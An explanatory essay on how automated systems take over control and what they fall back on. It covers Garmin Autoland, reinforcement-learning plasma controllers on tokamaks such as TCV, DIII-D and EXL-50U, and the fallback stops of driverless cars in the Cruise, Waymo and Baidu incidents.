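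The UK Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes what Autoland does once activated. It sets the aircraft's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday call. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, unless terrain or obstacles are close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. It looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter, and weighs factors such as weather, wind and runway length. It then flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop on the runway. If it loses its GPS signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns.

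Autoland cannot detect other aircraft and does not follow controllers' instructions. It may land against the direction of other traffic, and it will not abort a landing if the runway is blocked. The FAA accepted lower reliability from Autoland than it requires of automatic landing systems on airliners, because the alternative was an aircraft with nobody able to fly it. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, called such a situation "post-catastrophic".

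### The flight of 20 December 2025

In its first emergency use, Autoland took over from two pilots who were able to fly. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, as designed.

The pilots could have cancelled Autoland with one press of a button, but they left it on. It chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there, and broadcast over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. This false message led to early news reports that the pilots had been unable to fly. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the aircraft landed safely and was back in service the next day.

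The message was false because Autoland infers the pilots' condition from whether they respond. The software cannot distinguish two pilots who deliberately leave it on from two who are unconscious. Its fixed set of messages includes "pilot incapacitation" but none for a crew that is awake and watching. A message that the pilot had not responded to the system would have been true in either case.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, called the crew's choice "conservative judgment" and said the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. The choice is defensible because they had just lost cabin pressure, and if an oxygen mask had then failed, Autoland would already have been flying.

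The aircraft's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, and the argument for accepting its lower reliability depends on that limit. If Autoland failed in one landing in 20, it would still greatly improve the chances of an unconscious crew, who would otherwise almost certainly die. But if a healthy crew flying by hand would lose one aircraft in 10,000 emergencies, relying entirely on Autoland would be 500 times as dangerous.

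The King Air's pilots were watching Autoland, so they were not relying on it completely. But to supervise it well, they needed to know what it could not do, and The Air Current found that the flight manual does not mention that Autoland cannot break off a landing and try again. In an emergency, the pilot in command may legally depart from the rules, so the manual's limit does not settle whether the crew chose well. The FAA said it was investigating the flight.

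Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026, Autoland was available in more than 2,500 aircraft and had one recorded real-world activation. One success proves that the whole sequence can work outside a test, but it is almost no evidence of how often it will work. A system that failed half the time would have an even chance of producing the same record, and at the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. Garmin's test flights, which began in 2014, are much better evidence of reliability.

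The King Air flight cannot be counted as a save either, since its pilots could probably have landed the plane themselves. It is more useful as evidence about the design, because it exposed a situation that the designers had largely overlooked. The single activation across so many aircraft also suggests that Autoland rarely takes over without cause, although pilots may have cancelled others before anyone recorded them.

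### Acting late or acting early

| | Auto GCAS | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | A predicted path into the ground | Signs that the pilot may be unable to fly |
| Time for the pilot to respond first | Seconds | Up to two minutes |
| First action | Roll level and pull up | Usually fly straight and level for 25 seconds |
| If key data are missing | Switches itself off | Flies straight on if GPS fails |
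| End of intervention | When the terrain threat has passed | After landing, or when a pilot cancels |

Waiting to take control gives the pilot time to fix the problem and makes the aircraft's path easier to predict, since the prediction may need to cover only three seconds instead of thirty. But it also leaves fewer options. By the time Auto GCAS acts, a fighter may have only one manoeuvre left, and an error in the terrain map could make that manoeuvre fail. Autoland starts early enough to choose among airports and warn other pilots, but it has to make many more decisions and can take control for the rest of the flight from a pilot who was able to finish it.

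Auto GCAS intervenes based on the aircraft's path towards the ground, so it does not need to know why the pilot is not acting, whether unconscious or looking at a map. Autoland's automatic trigger depends on a judgement about the pilot, which is harder to measure than a flight path and was wrong the first time Autoland was used in an emergency.

Designers can also split an intervention into a mild step taken early and a drastic step taken later. After a loss of pressure, an aircraft with Autoland first descends to thicker air, which helps whether or not the pilots are conscious. It takes over the landing only if nobody has cancelled the descent. By then the pilots have had several minutes to object, and the thicker air has made them more likely to be able to.

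### How a pilot takes control back

A pilot can switch off an ordinary autopilot with a button on the control wheel, and a tone confirms that it is off. The FAA requires airliners to have such a button on both pilots' wheels. It also requires that an autopilot not create a hazard if a pilot overrides it by force.

Some systems let the pilot take control temporarily. Garmin's *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)* (2026) describes one in which the pilot holds down a button and flies by hand while the flight director updates its target to match the aircraft's new attitude. When the pilot releases the button, the autopilot can hold the new attitude instead of steering back to the old one.

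Autoland also stops at the press of a button, but here an accidental press could be fatal. Garmin worried that frightened passengers might interfere with the controls, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to air traffic controllers, away from the button that disconnects the autopilot. If someone cancels Autoland by mistake, the display shows how to restart it, according to 50SKYSHADES's *FAA certification for Garmin Autoland on general aviation aircraft achieved*.

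While Autoland was on, the King Air's pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency. To change channel, they would have had to cancel Autoland, so they could not leave the flying to the system while they corrected the false message directly with the controllers handling their flight.

For the civil version of Auto GCAS, LeClair and colleagues want a disconnect that gives the pilot immediate manual control. They leave open what should happen if the pilot does nothing once the aircraft is clear of the ground. The autopilot could disengage, stay on until the pilot switches it off, or return to its previous state. Staying on seems safest, because the pilot may still be unconscious and, if awake, can quickly switch it off.

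If pilots can easily take back control, they can also override an autopilot that is acting correctly. In the last seconds at Douala, the autopilot was reducing the bank while the captain was increasing it, and the captain's inputs overrode the autopilot's. An autopilot strong enough to resist him might have saved that aircraft, but pilots would be unable to correct such an autopilot when it was wrong.

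## Fusion experiments: a learned controller takes over a live plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. Researchers hope to generate power by fusing the nuclei. In today's experiments, a run, called a discharge, often lasts a few seconds. During the run, computers adjust the magnet coils thousands of times a second.

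Auto GCAS can leave a pilot in charge until a few seconds before a crash, but a controller that takes over a plasma may have only milliseconds to respond correctly. Researchers have nevertheless begun to hand live plasmas to neural networks that learned to control them in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev et al., 2026) lists five tokamaks on which teams have demonstrated this kind of control.

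### Why an uncontrolled plasma hits the wall

Most modern tokamaks stretch their ring of plasma so that its cross-section is taller than it is wide. Nelson, Garnier and colleagues (2024) explain in *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* that an elongated plasma has more volume and keeps its heat for longer. Coils above and below the plasma stretch it by pulling on the large electric current that flows around the ring. The pulls cancel out halfway between the coils. But if the plasma sinks slightly, the lower coils pull it down harder, and the pull keeps growing as it sinks, according to Cruz, Moret and colleagues (2014) in *An optimal real-time controller for vertical plasma stabilization*.

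For small movements, the net pull is roughly proportional to the distance the plasma has moved. The drift therefore follows the same equation as the balanced broom, dx/dt = a·x, and grows exponentially. The metal vessel slows the drift because the moving plasma induces currents in the metal that push back. The metal's resistance makes these currents fade, so the plasma keeps drifting.

Nelson and colleagues calculated growth rates of up to about 70 per second for plasma shapes near the normal operating point of SPARC, a tokamak designed by Commonwealth Fusion Systems. At that rate, a displacement grows tenfold in about 33 milliseconds (ln(10)/70 seconds). They also calculated the power supplies SPARC would need to recover from a displacement of 5% of the plasma's half-width, which amounts to choosing the size of its recoverable set.

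Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) simulated an elongated plasma drifting without control in *Roles of non-axisymmetric perturbations in free drift vertical displacement events on EAST*. In their simplest version, which kept the plasma symmetrical around the ring, its core reached the wall after about 30 milliseconds. It moved faster when they included the irregularities of a real plasma. *Algebraic motion of vertically displacing plasmas* (2017) finds that the drift slows close to a conducting wall, but by then the coils may be too weak to reverse it.

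When the plasma touches the wall, it rapidly loses its heat and current, which physicists call a disruption. *Towards Control of Steady State Plasma on Tore Supra* (2007) reports that disruptions can put forces of up to a hundred tons on a tokamak's structure. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts 95 disruptions in 251 recent discharges on that machine, which belongs to the Chinese company ENN. Uncontrolled vertical movement caused 77% of them.

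If the controller outputs zero or holds its last output, the plasma soon disrupts, because a fixed correction cannot balance an unstable system for long. *Praxist* (2026) includes a simulated tokamak task whose performance floor is a controller that applies the planned voltages without corrections.

To continue its predecessor's control rule, a controller must measure the plasma's position. Cruz and colleagues designed a way to bridge short gaps in that measurement by calculating in advance a timed sequence of switches in the coil voltage from one extreme to the other. This keeps the plasma stable only if the gap is shorter than the sequence and nothing else disturbs the plasma during the gap.

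### TCV in 2022: a handover at a set time

The first learned controller to run a tokamak's magnets did so on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how a conventional controller formed the plasma and held it steady. In one discharge, a neural network then took over after 0.0872 seconds and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

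The team trained the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. Every training run started from the plasma state expected at the handover, which the team had reconstructed from an earlier experiment, so the network had practised this particular takeover many times.

In another discharge, the network stretched the plasma until the instability's growth rate exceeded 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement grows tenfold in 1.6 milliseconds, enough time for the network to send about 16 commands. A successor has no time to study such a system after taking over, so it must already have learned what to do.

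When the network's only task was to maintain the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which eliminated the vertical instability and gave the network more time to respond. A rounder plasma holds heat less well, but it would be a good fallback for a successor that does not yet have information about the experiment's purpose.

Ghim Young-chul, an outside researcher at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, questioned in Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check* how well the method would work with superconducting coils, whose currents respond with a delay. Adishchev and colleagues' list now includes EAST, a superconducting tokamak in China, so the delay does not rule the method out.

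### Handing over without a jump

Engineers call a transfer "bumpless" if the command does not jump when the controller changes. A jump can happen even if both controllers are well designed. Many controllers calculate their command by adding several terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the gap between the measured value and its target. The integral term accumulates past errors, so it keeps changing until the error is zero and then stays constant.

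Suppose a coil needs a steady 60 volts to keep its current on target. The predecessor has been running for some time and the error is zero, so its proportional term is zero and its integral term supplies all 60 volts. The successor has the same settings, but its integral term starts at zero, so with no present error it commands 0 volts.

The successor will recover, but only after the current has strayed from its target. Suppose that at 0 volts the current decays with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, and that the successor adds 2.4 volts for each percent of error, plus an integral term that grows by 24 volts per second for each percent. The current then falls to 16% below target after 46 milliseconds and takes about a third of a second to return to within 1% of target.

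Starting the successor's integral term at 60 removes the jump. If there is an error at the handover, the starting value should be

predecessor's last command − successor's proportional term.

With the current 2% below target, the proportional term supplies 4.8 volts, so the integral term should start at 55.2.

This makes the successor briefly hold its predecessor's last command, whether or not that command was right, and then act on its own measurements. Copying the last command would have kept the engine running at Nogales but left Air France 447 short of thrust.

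The 2022 TCV network calculates each command from the latest measurements, so its first command may differ from the previous controller's last. It has no integral term to set at the handover, but it also cannot accumulate past errors, and some quantities settled slightly off target. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, reduced this offset for the plasma current in simulation by giving the network the average of its past errors. That average also needs a starting value, and if it starts afresh at the handover, a few noisy readings can dominate it at first.

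A newer TCV controller takes over gradually to avoid a sudden jump in the target currents. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026), a neural network calculates target currents for the coils that shape the plasma, and conventional controllers produce those currents. In one discharge, the conventional controllers followed pre-programmed targets for the first 0.175 seconds. Over the next 25 milliseconds, the targets moved linearly from the programmed values to the network's. If a coil's programmed target were 1,000 amps and the network's were 1,100, the target would be 1,020 amps after 5 milliseconds and 1,100 after 25.

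A strongly elongated plasma could hit the wall in those 25 milliseconds if nothing controlled it. The blend is safe because a fast conventional controller keeps the plasma from drifting up or down throughout, and only the targets change. Blending also assumes that a mixture of two plans is a good plan. That is reasonable for two similar coil currents, but if one driver would swerve left around an obstacle and another would swerve right, averaging their steering would send the car into the obstacle.

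Adishchev and colleagues instead start each target at the value measured at the handover and move it steadily to the desired value, so the initial error is zero. Their controller, so far tested only in simulation, takes over a small, round plasma touching EAST's inner wall. It has to increase the current, stretch the plasma and pull it off the wall. This remained difficult even with a smooth start. In 1,024 test runs, the controller formed the intended type of plasma in 86% and still had it at the end, 1.2 seconds after the takeover, in 58%. For the highest third of target currents, only 28% lasted to the end. The team believes the machine could not have reached many of the failed targets without extra heating.

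### DIII-D: taking over in mid-discharge

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) built a neural network that could override the standard shape controller on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, partway through a discharge. This let them use the end of other scientists' experiments without affecting the earlier part. They assumed the plasma would already be close to its target shape, so the network mainly had to keep it there.

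But the plasma's temperature and pressure could vary a good deal. To train their first controller, the team took 119 starting states from five earlier discharges. They varied the temperature at the plasma's centre from roughly 12 to 58 million °C, changed the initial coil currents by up to 100 amps, and added noise to the sensor readings.

No training run lasted more than one second. In its first test on the machine, the network controlled the plasma for half a second, and in the next discharge for three seconds. Three seconds into that discharge, the team switched off a separate fast controller that had been helping to hold the plasma's vertical position. Control was no worse for the rest of the discharge.

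This is encouraging, though a longer run is not necessarily a harder test. The network has no memory, so elapsed time does not affect its control unless the plasma drifts into conditions that were not covered in training. The stronger heating in this discharge did take the plasma somewhat outside those training conditions. The network kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall.

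The team then changed how it modelled temperature and pressure in training. Across 11 later discharges, one of the new controllers usually kept the average error in the plasma's boundary within 1.2 centimetres. Changes in heating no longer visibly shifted the plasma's centre.

### EXL-50U: comparing the old controller with the new one

The experiments differ in how much control changed hands.

| Experiment | What the network took over | What conventional controllers kept |
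|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022 | Voltages of all 19 control coils | None of the magnetic control |
| DIII-D, 2025 | Commands to 18 shaping coils | Fast vertical control, for part of the test |
| TCV, 2026 | Target currents for the shaping coils | Fast vertical control, horizontal position and plasma current |
| EXL-50U, 2026 | Voltage of the vertical control coil | Shape and horizontal position |

The network on EXL-50U took over a small part of the control, but it was the part that allowed the least time to respond. Xing and colleagues report more than ten discharges in which the network took over and kept the plasma's vertical position stable for as long as planned.

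On seven of these discharges, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under the old controller (450 to 550 milliseconds into the discharge) with the first 100 under the network (550 to 650). The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the network used less coil voltage on all seven.

Xing and colleagues point out that this is "not a simultaneous A/B test". The old controller always went first, so the comparison was not randomised either. If plasmas on this machine tend to become calmer after 550 milliseconds, any controller would need less voltage in the later window. The network also took over a plasma that the old controller had already steadied.

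If the two controllers were equally likely to use less voltage in each discharge, the probability that the network would use less in all seven would be 1 in 128. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but a consistent difference between the earlier and later windows would produce the same result. The team could separate the controller's effect from the effect of timing by choosing at random which controller goes first. It could also leave the old controller on for both windows in some discharges to see whether the voltage still falls.

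The simulations make it more likely that the saving is real, because both controllers ran with the same plasma and the same noise. In one test with a moving target, the network used about 24 volts (root mean square) and the old controller about 36. However, the network's error, weighted towards the later part of the run, was about twice the old controller's. Adding an integral term cut that error to less than half the old controller's but raised the voltage to about 30.

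In one real discharge, the network stayed in control for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current ramped down. The plasma drifted from its target and oscillated more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model they had used to train the network. That is plausible, but the old controller did not handle the same ramp-down, so it might have performed poorly too.

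The plasma made large vertical movements when control passed from the network back to the machine's usual controller. Xing and colleagues do not count these movements because they fell outside the test window. But the state in which an outgoing controller leaves the plasma affects whatever comes next. In the 2022 TCV demonstration, the network returned the plasma to the condition it was in when the network took over, then reduced the current for shutdown.

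### Discharge 87970: an orderly shutdown that caused a disruption

Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could treat any state outside the network's training range as a failure and activate its protection systems. This sets a clear point at which the network gives up control. Whether the handover is safe depends on what the protection systems do next.

Operators cannot just cut the power, because a plasma needs control until its current has gone. *Towards Control of Steady State Plasma on Tore Supra* reports that when the French tokamak ended a pulse, it stopped heating and fuelling the plasma but kept controlling its position until it detected no more current. Shutdown can also be harder than normal operation. Nelson and colleagues examined shapes that SPARC's plasma might take as it pulls away from the wall during a ramp-down. At that distance the wall slows the plasma's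 drift less, and for some of these shapes the drift had a growth rate above 100 per second.

In TCV discharge 87970, Wang and colleagues tested whether their controller could end the discharge early. A tokamak drives its plasma current partly like a transformer, by steadily changing the current in a central coil. The coil's current has a limit, so this drive eventually runs out. The team set an alarm to go off when too little remained, as a simple stand-in for faults that might force a real reactor to stop.

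The alarm went off and the controller began the ramp-down. It reduced the plasma current under good control and made the plasma less elongated, which should have made it easier to hold. But TCV has a separate protection system that detects disruptions. Plasma current collapses in a disruption, so the system treats a rapid change in current as a warning sign. It misclassified the ramp-down as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused an actual disruption.

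The ramp-down was a fallback that depended on working hardware, and the protection system disabled some of that hardware. Disabling it may be sensible when a plasma is already collapsing, since there is little left to control. But this plasma was still under control, and disabling the hardware turned an orderly shutdown into the event that both systems were meant to prevent. The ramp-down had worked in simulation, where no protection system intervened.

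Wang and colleagues say that their controller did not cause the disruption, and describe the problem as integration with older systems. The controller did follow its plan. But an agent that takes over a machine inherits all of it, including any equipment that can overrule the agent, so a shutdown plan that leaves out the protection system is incomplete.

One proposed remedy is to adjust the detector's threshold so that it tolerates faster ramp-downs, though this could also make it slower to recognise a real disruption. The other is to coordinate planned changes with the protection system in advance, so that the detector could then look for departures from the plan. If the plan is to reduce the current by 20 kiloamps over the next 10 milliseconds, the detector would raise an alarm at a fall of 60 kiloamps but not at a fall of 20.

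Coordination seems the better remedy, but the plan comes from the controller whose failures the protection system is supposed to catch. A faulty controller could send a plan for a dangerous ramp-down and then follow it exactly, so the protection system would need its own limits on which plans to accept.

A single supervisor could also choose between the responses, which would prevent two parts of the control system from choosing conflicting ones. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes a supervisor for TCV that switches between normal operation, a backup plan, shutdown and disruption mitigation, depending on what has gone wrong. The team used it to avoid disruptions in experiments at the plasma density limit. But the supervisor can fail, so a tokamak would still need independent protection,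 and the supervisor would have to signal to that protection system when a shutdown is deliberate.

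## Driverless cars: when stopping is the wrong fallback

Stopping is the usual fallback for a driverless car that meets something it cannot handle, because a car can brake to a halt in seconds and needs no control once parked. An aircraft, by contrast, needs control until it has landed, and a plasma needs it until its current has gone. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car that had already stopped moved again to find a better place to stop, and dragged a woman trapped underneath it. In 2025, also in San Francisco, driverless cars stood in the middle of the street and held up traffic.

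### What counts as a safe stop

Such a car tries to reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, the standards body SAE International's classification of driving automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes it as a state into which a person or an automated system can bring a vehicle to make a crash less likely when the journey cannot or should not continue. The fallback that gets the vehicle there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

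A "minimal risk condition" need not carry the least possible risk. Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. On a loose reading, a car stopped in a motorway lane could qualify.

The best place to stop depends on the road and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, stopping in a straight line and stopping within the lane.

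UN Regulation 157 (2020) applies to cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways but still have a driver available to take over. It sets out what the car must do if the driver does not respond when asked to do so.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Warns the driver, clears other activities from its screens and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and adds a physical signal, such as vibration |
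| From 10 seconds | Switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| About 14 seconds at 60 km/h, or 19 at 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill |

The driver can take over at any point, and the car may skip the ten-second wait if it has a severe fault. Ten seconds is ample for the average driver, who needed less than three in takeover experiments, but not for the slowest. The regulation originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, at which the car travels about 200 metres between requesting a takeover and coming to a stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes. At that speed the car needs about 520 metres, and if it stops in its lane, the traffic behind may be approaching just as fast.

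A driverless car has nobody on board to ask what to do. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and build a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The forum's members were still amending the fallback requirements that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Another version of the rules is for countries outside the UN's older vehicle agreement, each of which must put it into effect through its own rules, according to the law firm Sidley (2026).

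An inspector can check a braking limit on a test track. A safety case can cover far more, including whether stopping makes sense on a particular kind of road, but only if its writers anticipate the situation.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian walking against the signal had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

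Cruise (2024) later published a technical analysis it commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, with the car 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
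| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software chose its response partly by where on the car the collision had occurred, which it inferred from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The pedestrian was so close that the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The leg was bent out towards the next lane, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but for a side collision the software chose the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

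The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected that spot and searched for another.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to a scrape along the side, when the other party is next to the car and traffic is coming up behind. But it is safe only if the road under the car and just ahead of it is empty. That road is empty in nearly every case where a car pulls over, but in this one it had stopped being empty two seconds earlier.

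The car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because the pedestrian's body resisted its motion, which made the wheels turn at different speeds, and the software treated the difference as a fault. Cruise graded faults on a five-step scale. At the third step a car would pull over, at the fourth it would slow to a stop while avoiding places like junctions, and at the fifth it would stop in its lane. The scale ranked faults by how well the car could still drive, so it did not cover a car in perfect working order with a person underneath it. The collision software was supposed to recognise that situation, but it had misidentified the pedestrian's position.

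Staying still was the right default here and would have had few drawbacks. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so they were at most about three seconds too late to stop it from setting off. One of them had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps. The emergency crew who arrived eight minutes after the crash asked the staff to keep the car where it was. Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote help after any collision and should not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Waiting would have blocked one lane, but the emergency services would have needed to close it anyway after such a serious crash.

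Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This finding is somewhat more credible because it was unfavorable to Cruise, which paid for the analysis. Exponent's view that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her deserves more caution, though the times in the table make it plausible.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled its software because it could make a car pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary", according to a filing by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. California had already suspended the company's permits, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging.

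Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism led the company to design its cars to clear the road quickly. If he is right, the attempt to prevent those obstructions helped cause a different kind of harm. He also reports that some Cruise staff described the crash as an "insane hypothetical", which is a warning for anyone who will write or read safety cases under the new UN rules.

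### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Videos showed Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that choice. So many lights were out that requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

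Waymo introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Holding still causes almost no disruption if an answer comes within seconds, but if it takes many minutes, the car is in effect parked in a junction.

The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This suggests that the rule often worked, but the company doesn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long. As the power cut continued and the city urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended the service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and update its training for emergency crews.

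Before Waymo published its account, Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected the staff's suggestions. Waymo's account makes the backlog the most likely cause, but a car should be ready for all three. If the network is down, extra staff wouldn't help, and the car needs a safe action to take when no answer comes, such as taking its turn at the junction or pulling over slowly to the kerb.

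### More cars stop in 2026

A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, a traffic officer said in a video quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, and that there were some minor collisions. The police said nobody was injured.

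One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of a ring road, with trucks speeding past on both sides. He told reporters that the car's emergency call system was useless, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into traffic. Gioino (2026) reports that Beijing responded within weeks by suspending some of the industry's expansion.

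On 4 July, crowds leaving a fireworks display in San Francisco caused an hours-long traffic jam. Waymo cars caught in it apparently ran out of battery and stopped where they were, some in junctions (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Waymo employees and the city's emergency services, mainly the fire department, took several hours to clear them. By the time they stopped, the cars had no other fallback. They would have needed to leave the jam or park while they still had some charge.

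### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

| Choice | Who is most at risk | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Passengers, traffic behind, and people waiting for an ambulance | After a collision, or when the car cannot see or steer reliably |
| Pull over | Pedestrians and cyclists beside the car, and anyone under it | After a minor fault, with a clear path to the kerb or shoulder |
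| Drive on | People and vehicles ahead | When the car can still see well and knows the rules for the situation |

The danger of stopping in a lane depends on the speed of the traffic and the length of the stop. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, a two-hour stop makes 2,000 drivers brake or swerve. A vehicle that does neither and hits the stopped car at 80 km/h has four times the energy it would have at 40 km/h, so a stop that would be a nuisance on a city street can be deadly on a ring road.

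Waymo's troubles in 2026 also show why a car should not simply drive on. On the night of the fireworks, two of its cars drove over small fireworks in the road and caught fire. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). California still barred Waymo from its freeways in November, calling the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

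One argument for stopping by default is that a stationary car cannot run anyone over. Stopping is also easy to test and simple enough for a car that may be failing, because braking in a straight line requires no map, no gap in the next lane and no judgement about what other drivers will do. Companies can also argue that caution appears to be working overall. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) cites Waymo data showing that the company's cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries.

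Maxwell discusses a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses. Crash statistics would not include a patient who died because a parked robotaxi delayed the ambulance. City officials in San Francisco had made similar complaints about Cruise before the 2023 collision. Smith argues that emergency crews are effectively subsidising the industry by dealing with the cars it leaves in the road.

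Smith also wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition. J3016 classes a car as level 4 if it can reach this condition without a human driver, and as level 3 if it relies on a person to take over. He says a car is arguably only level 3 if it pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, while waiting for remote help. That would give companies a reason to care where their cars stop. SAE may instead rename the term "mitigated risk condition", which would be more accurate but require even less of companies.

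The two sides are partly talking about different moments. Braking to a halt is often the best thing to do in the next five seconds, and companies are right to make it easy. But a car stopped in a live lane has limited time before a truck fails to brake or an ambulance needs to get through. After a collision, the car should use that time to check for people nearby. If there has been no contact and its sensors and steering still work, it should normally move out of the way.

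### Why a fallback can fail when a whole fleet uses it

When one robotaxi stops, other drivers can usually go around it, a remote worker can attend to it, and a recovery crew can collect it. If a hundred stop at the same time, they can use up the spare road space, remote workers and recovery crews that this fallback depends on.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing remote help in any given minute. On average, one car a minute asks for help. If the cars' problems are unrelated, ten or more will ask in the same minute only about once in 17 years of continuous operation. On that assumption, a team that can answer ten requests a minute looks more than large enough.

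A power cut gives all the cars the same problem. If they now send 15 requests a minute and the staff answer ten, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Giving cars the information to decide for themselves has a modest effect on any one car, but it can prevent this backlog. If it halves requests to 7.5 a minute, the same staff can keep up.

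Stopped cars can also block one another, and Smith noticed some robotaxis doing so in photographs of the power cut. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car as a separate case. Handling the oldest request first could mean spending time on cars that have nowhere to go.

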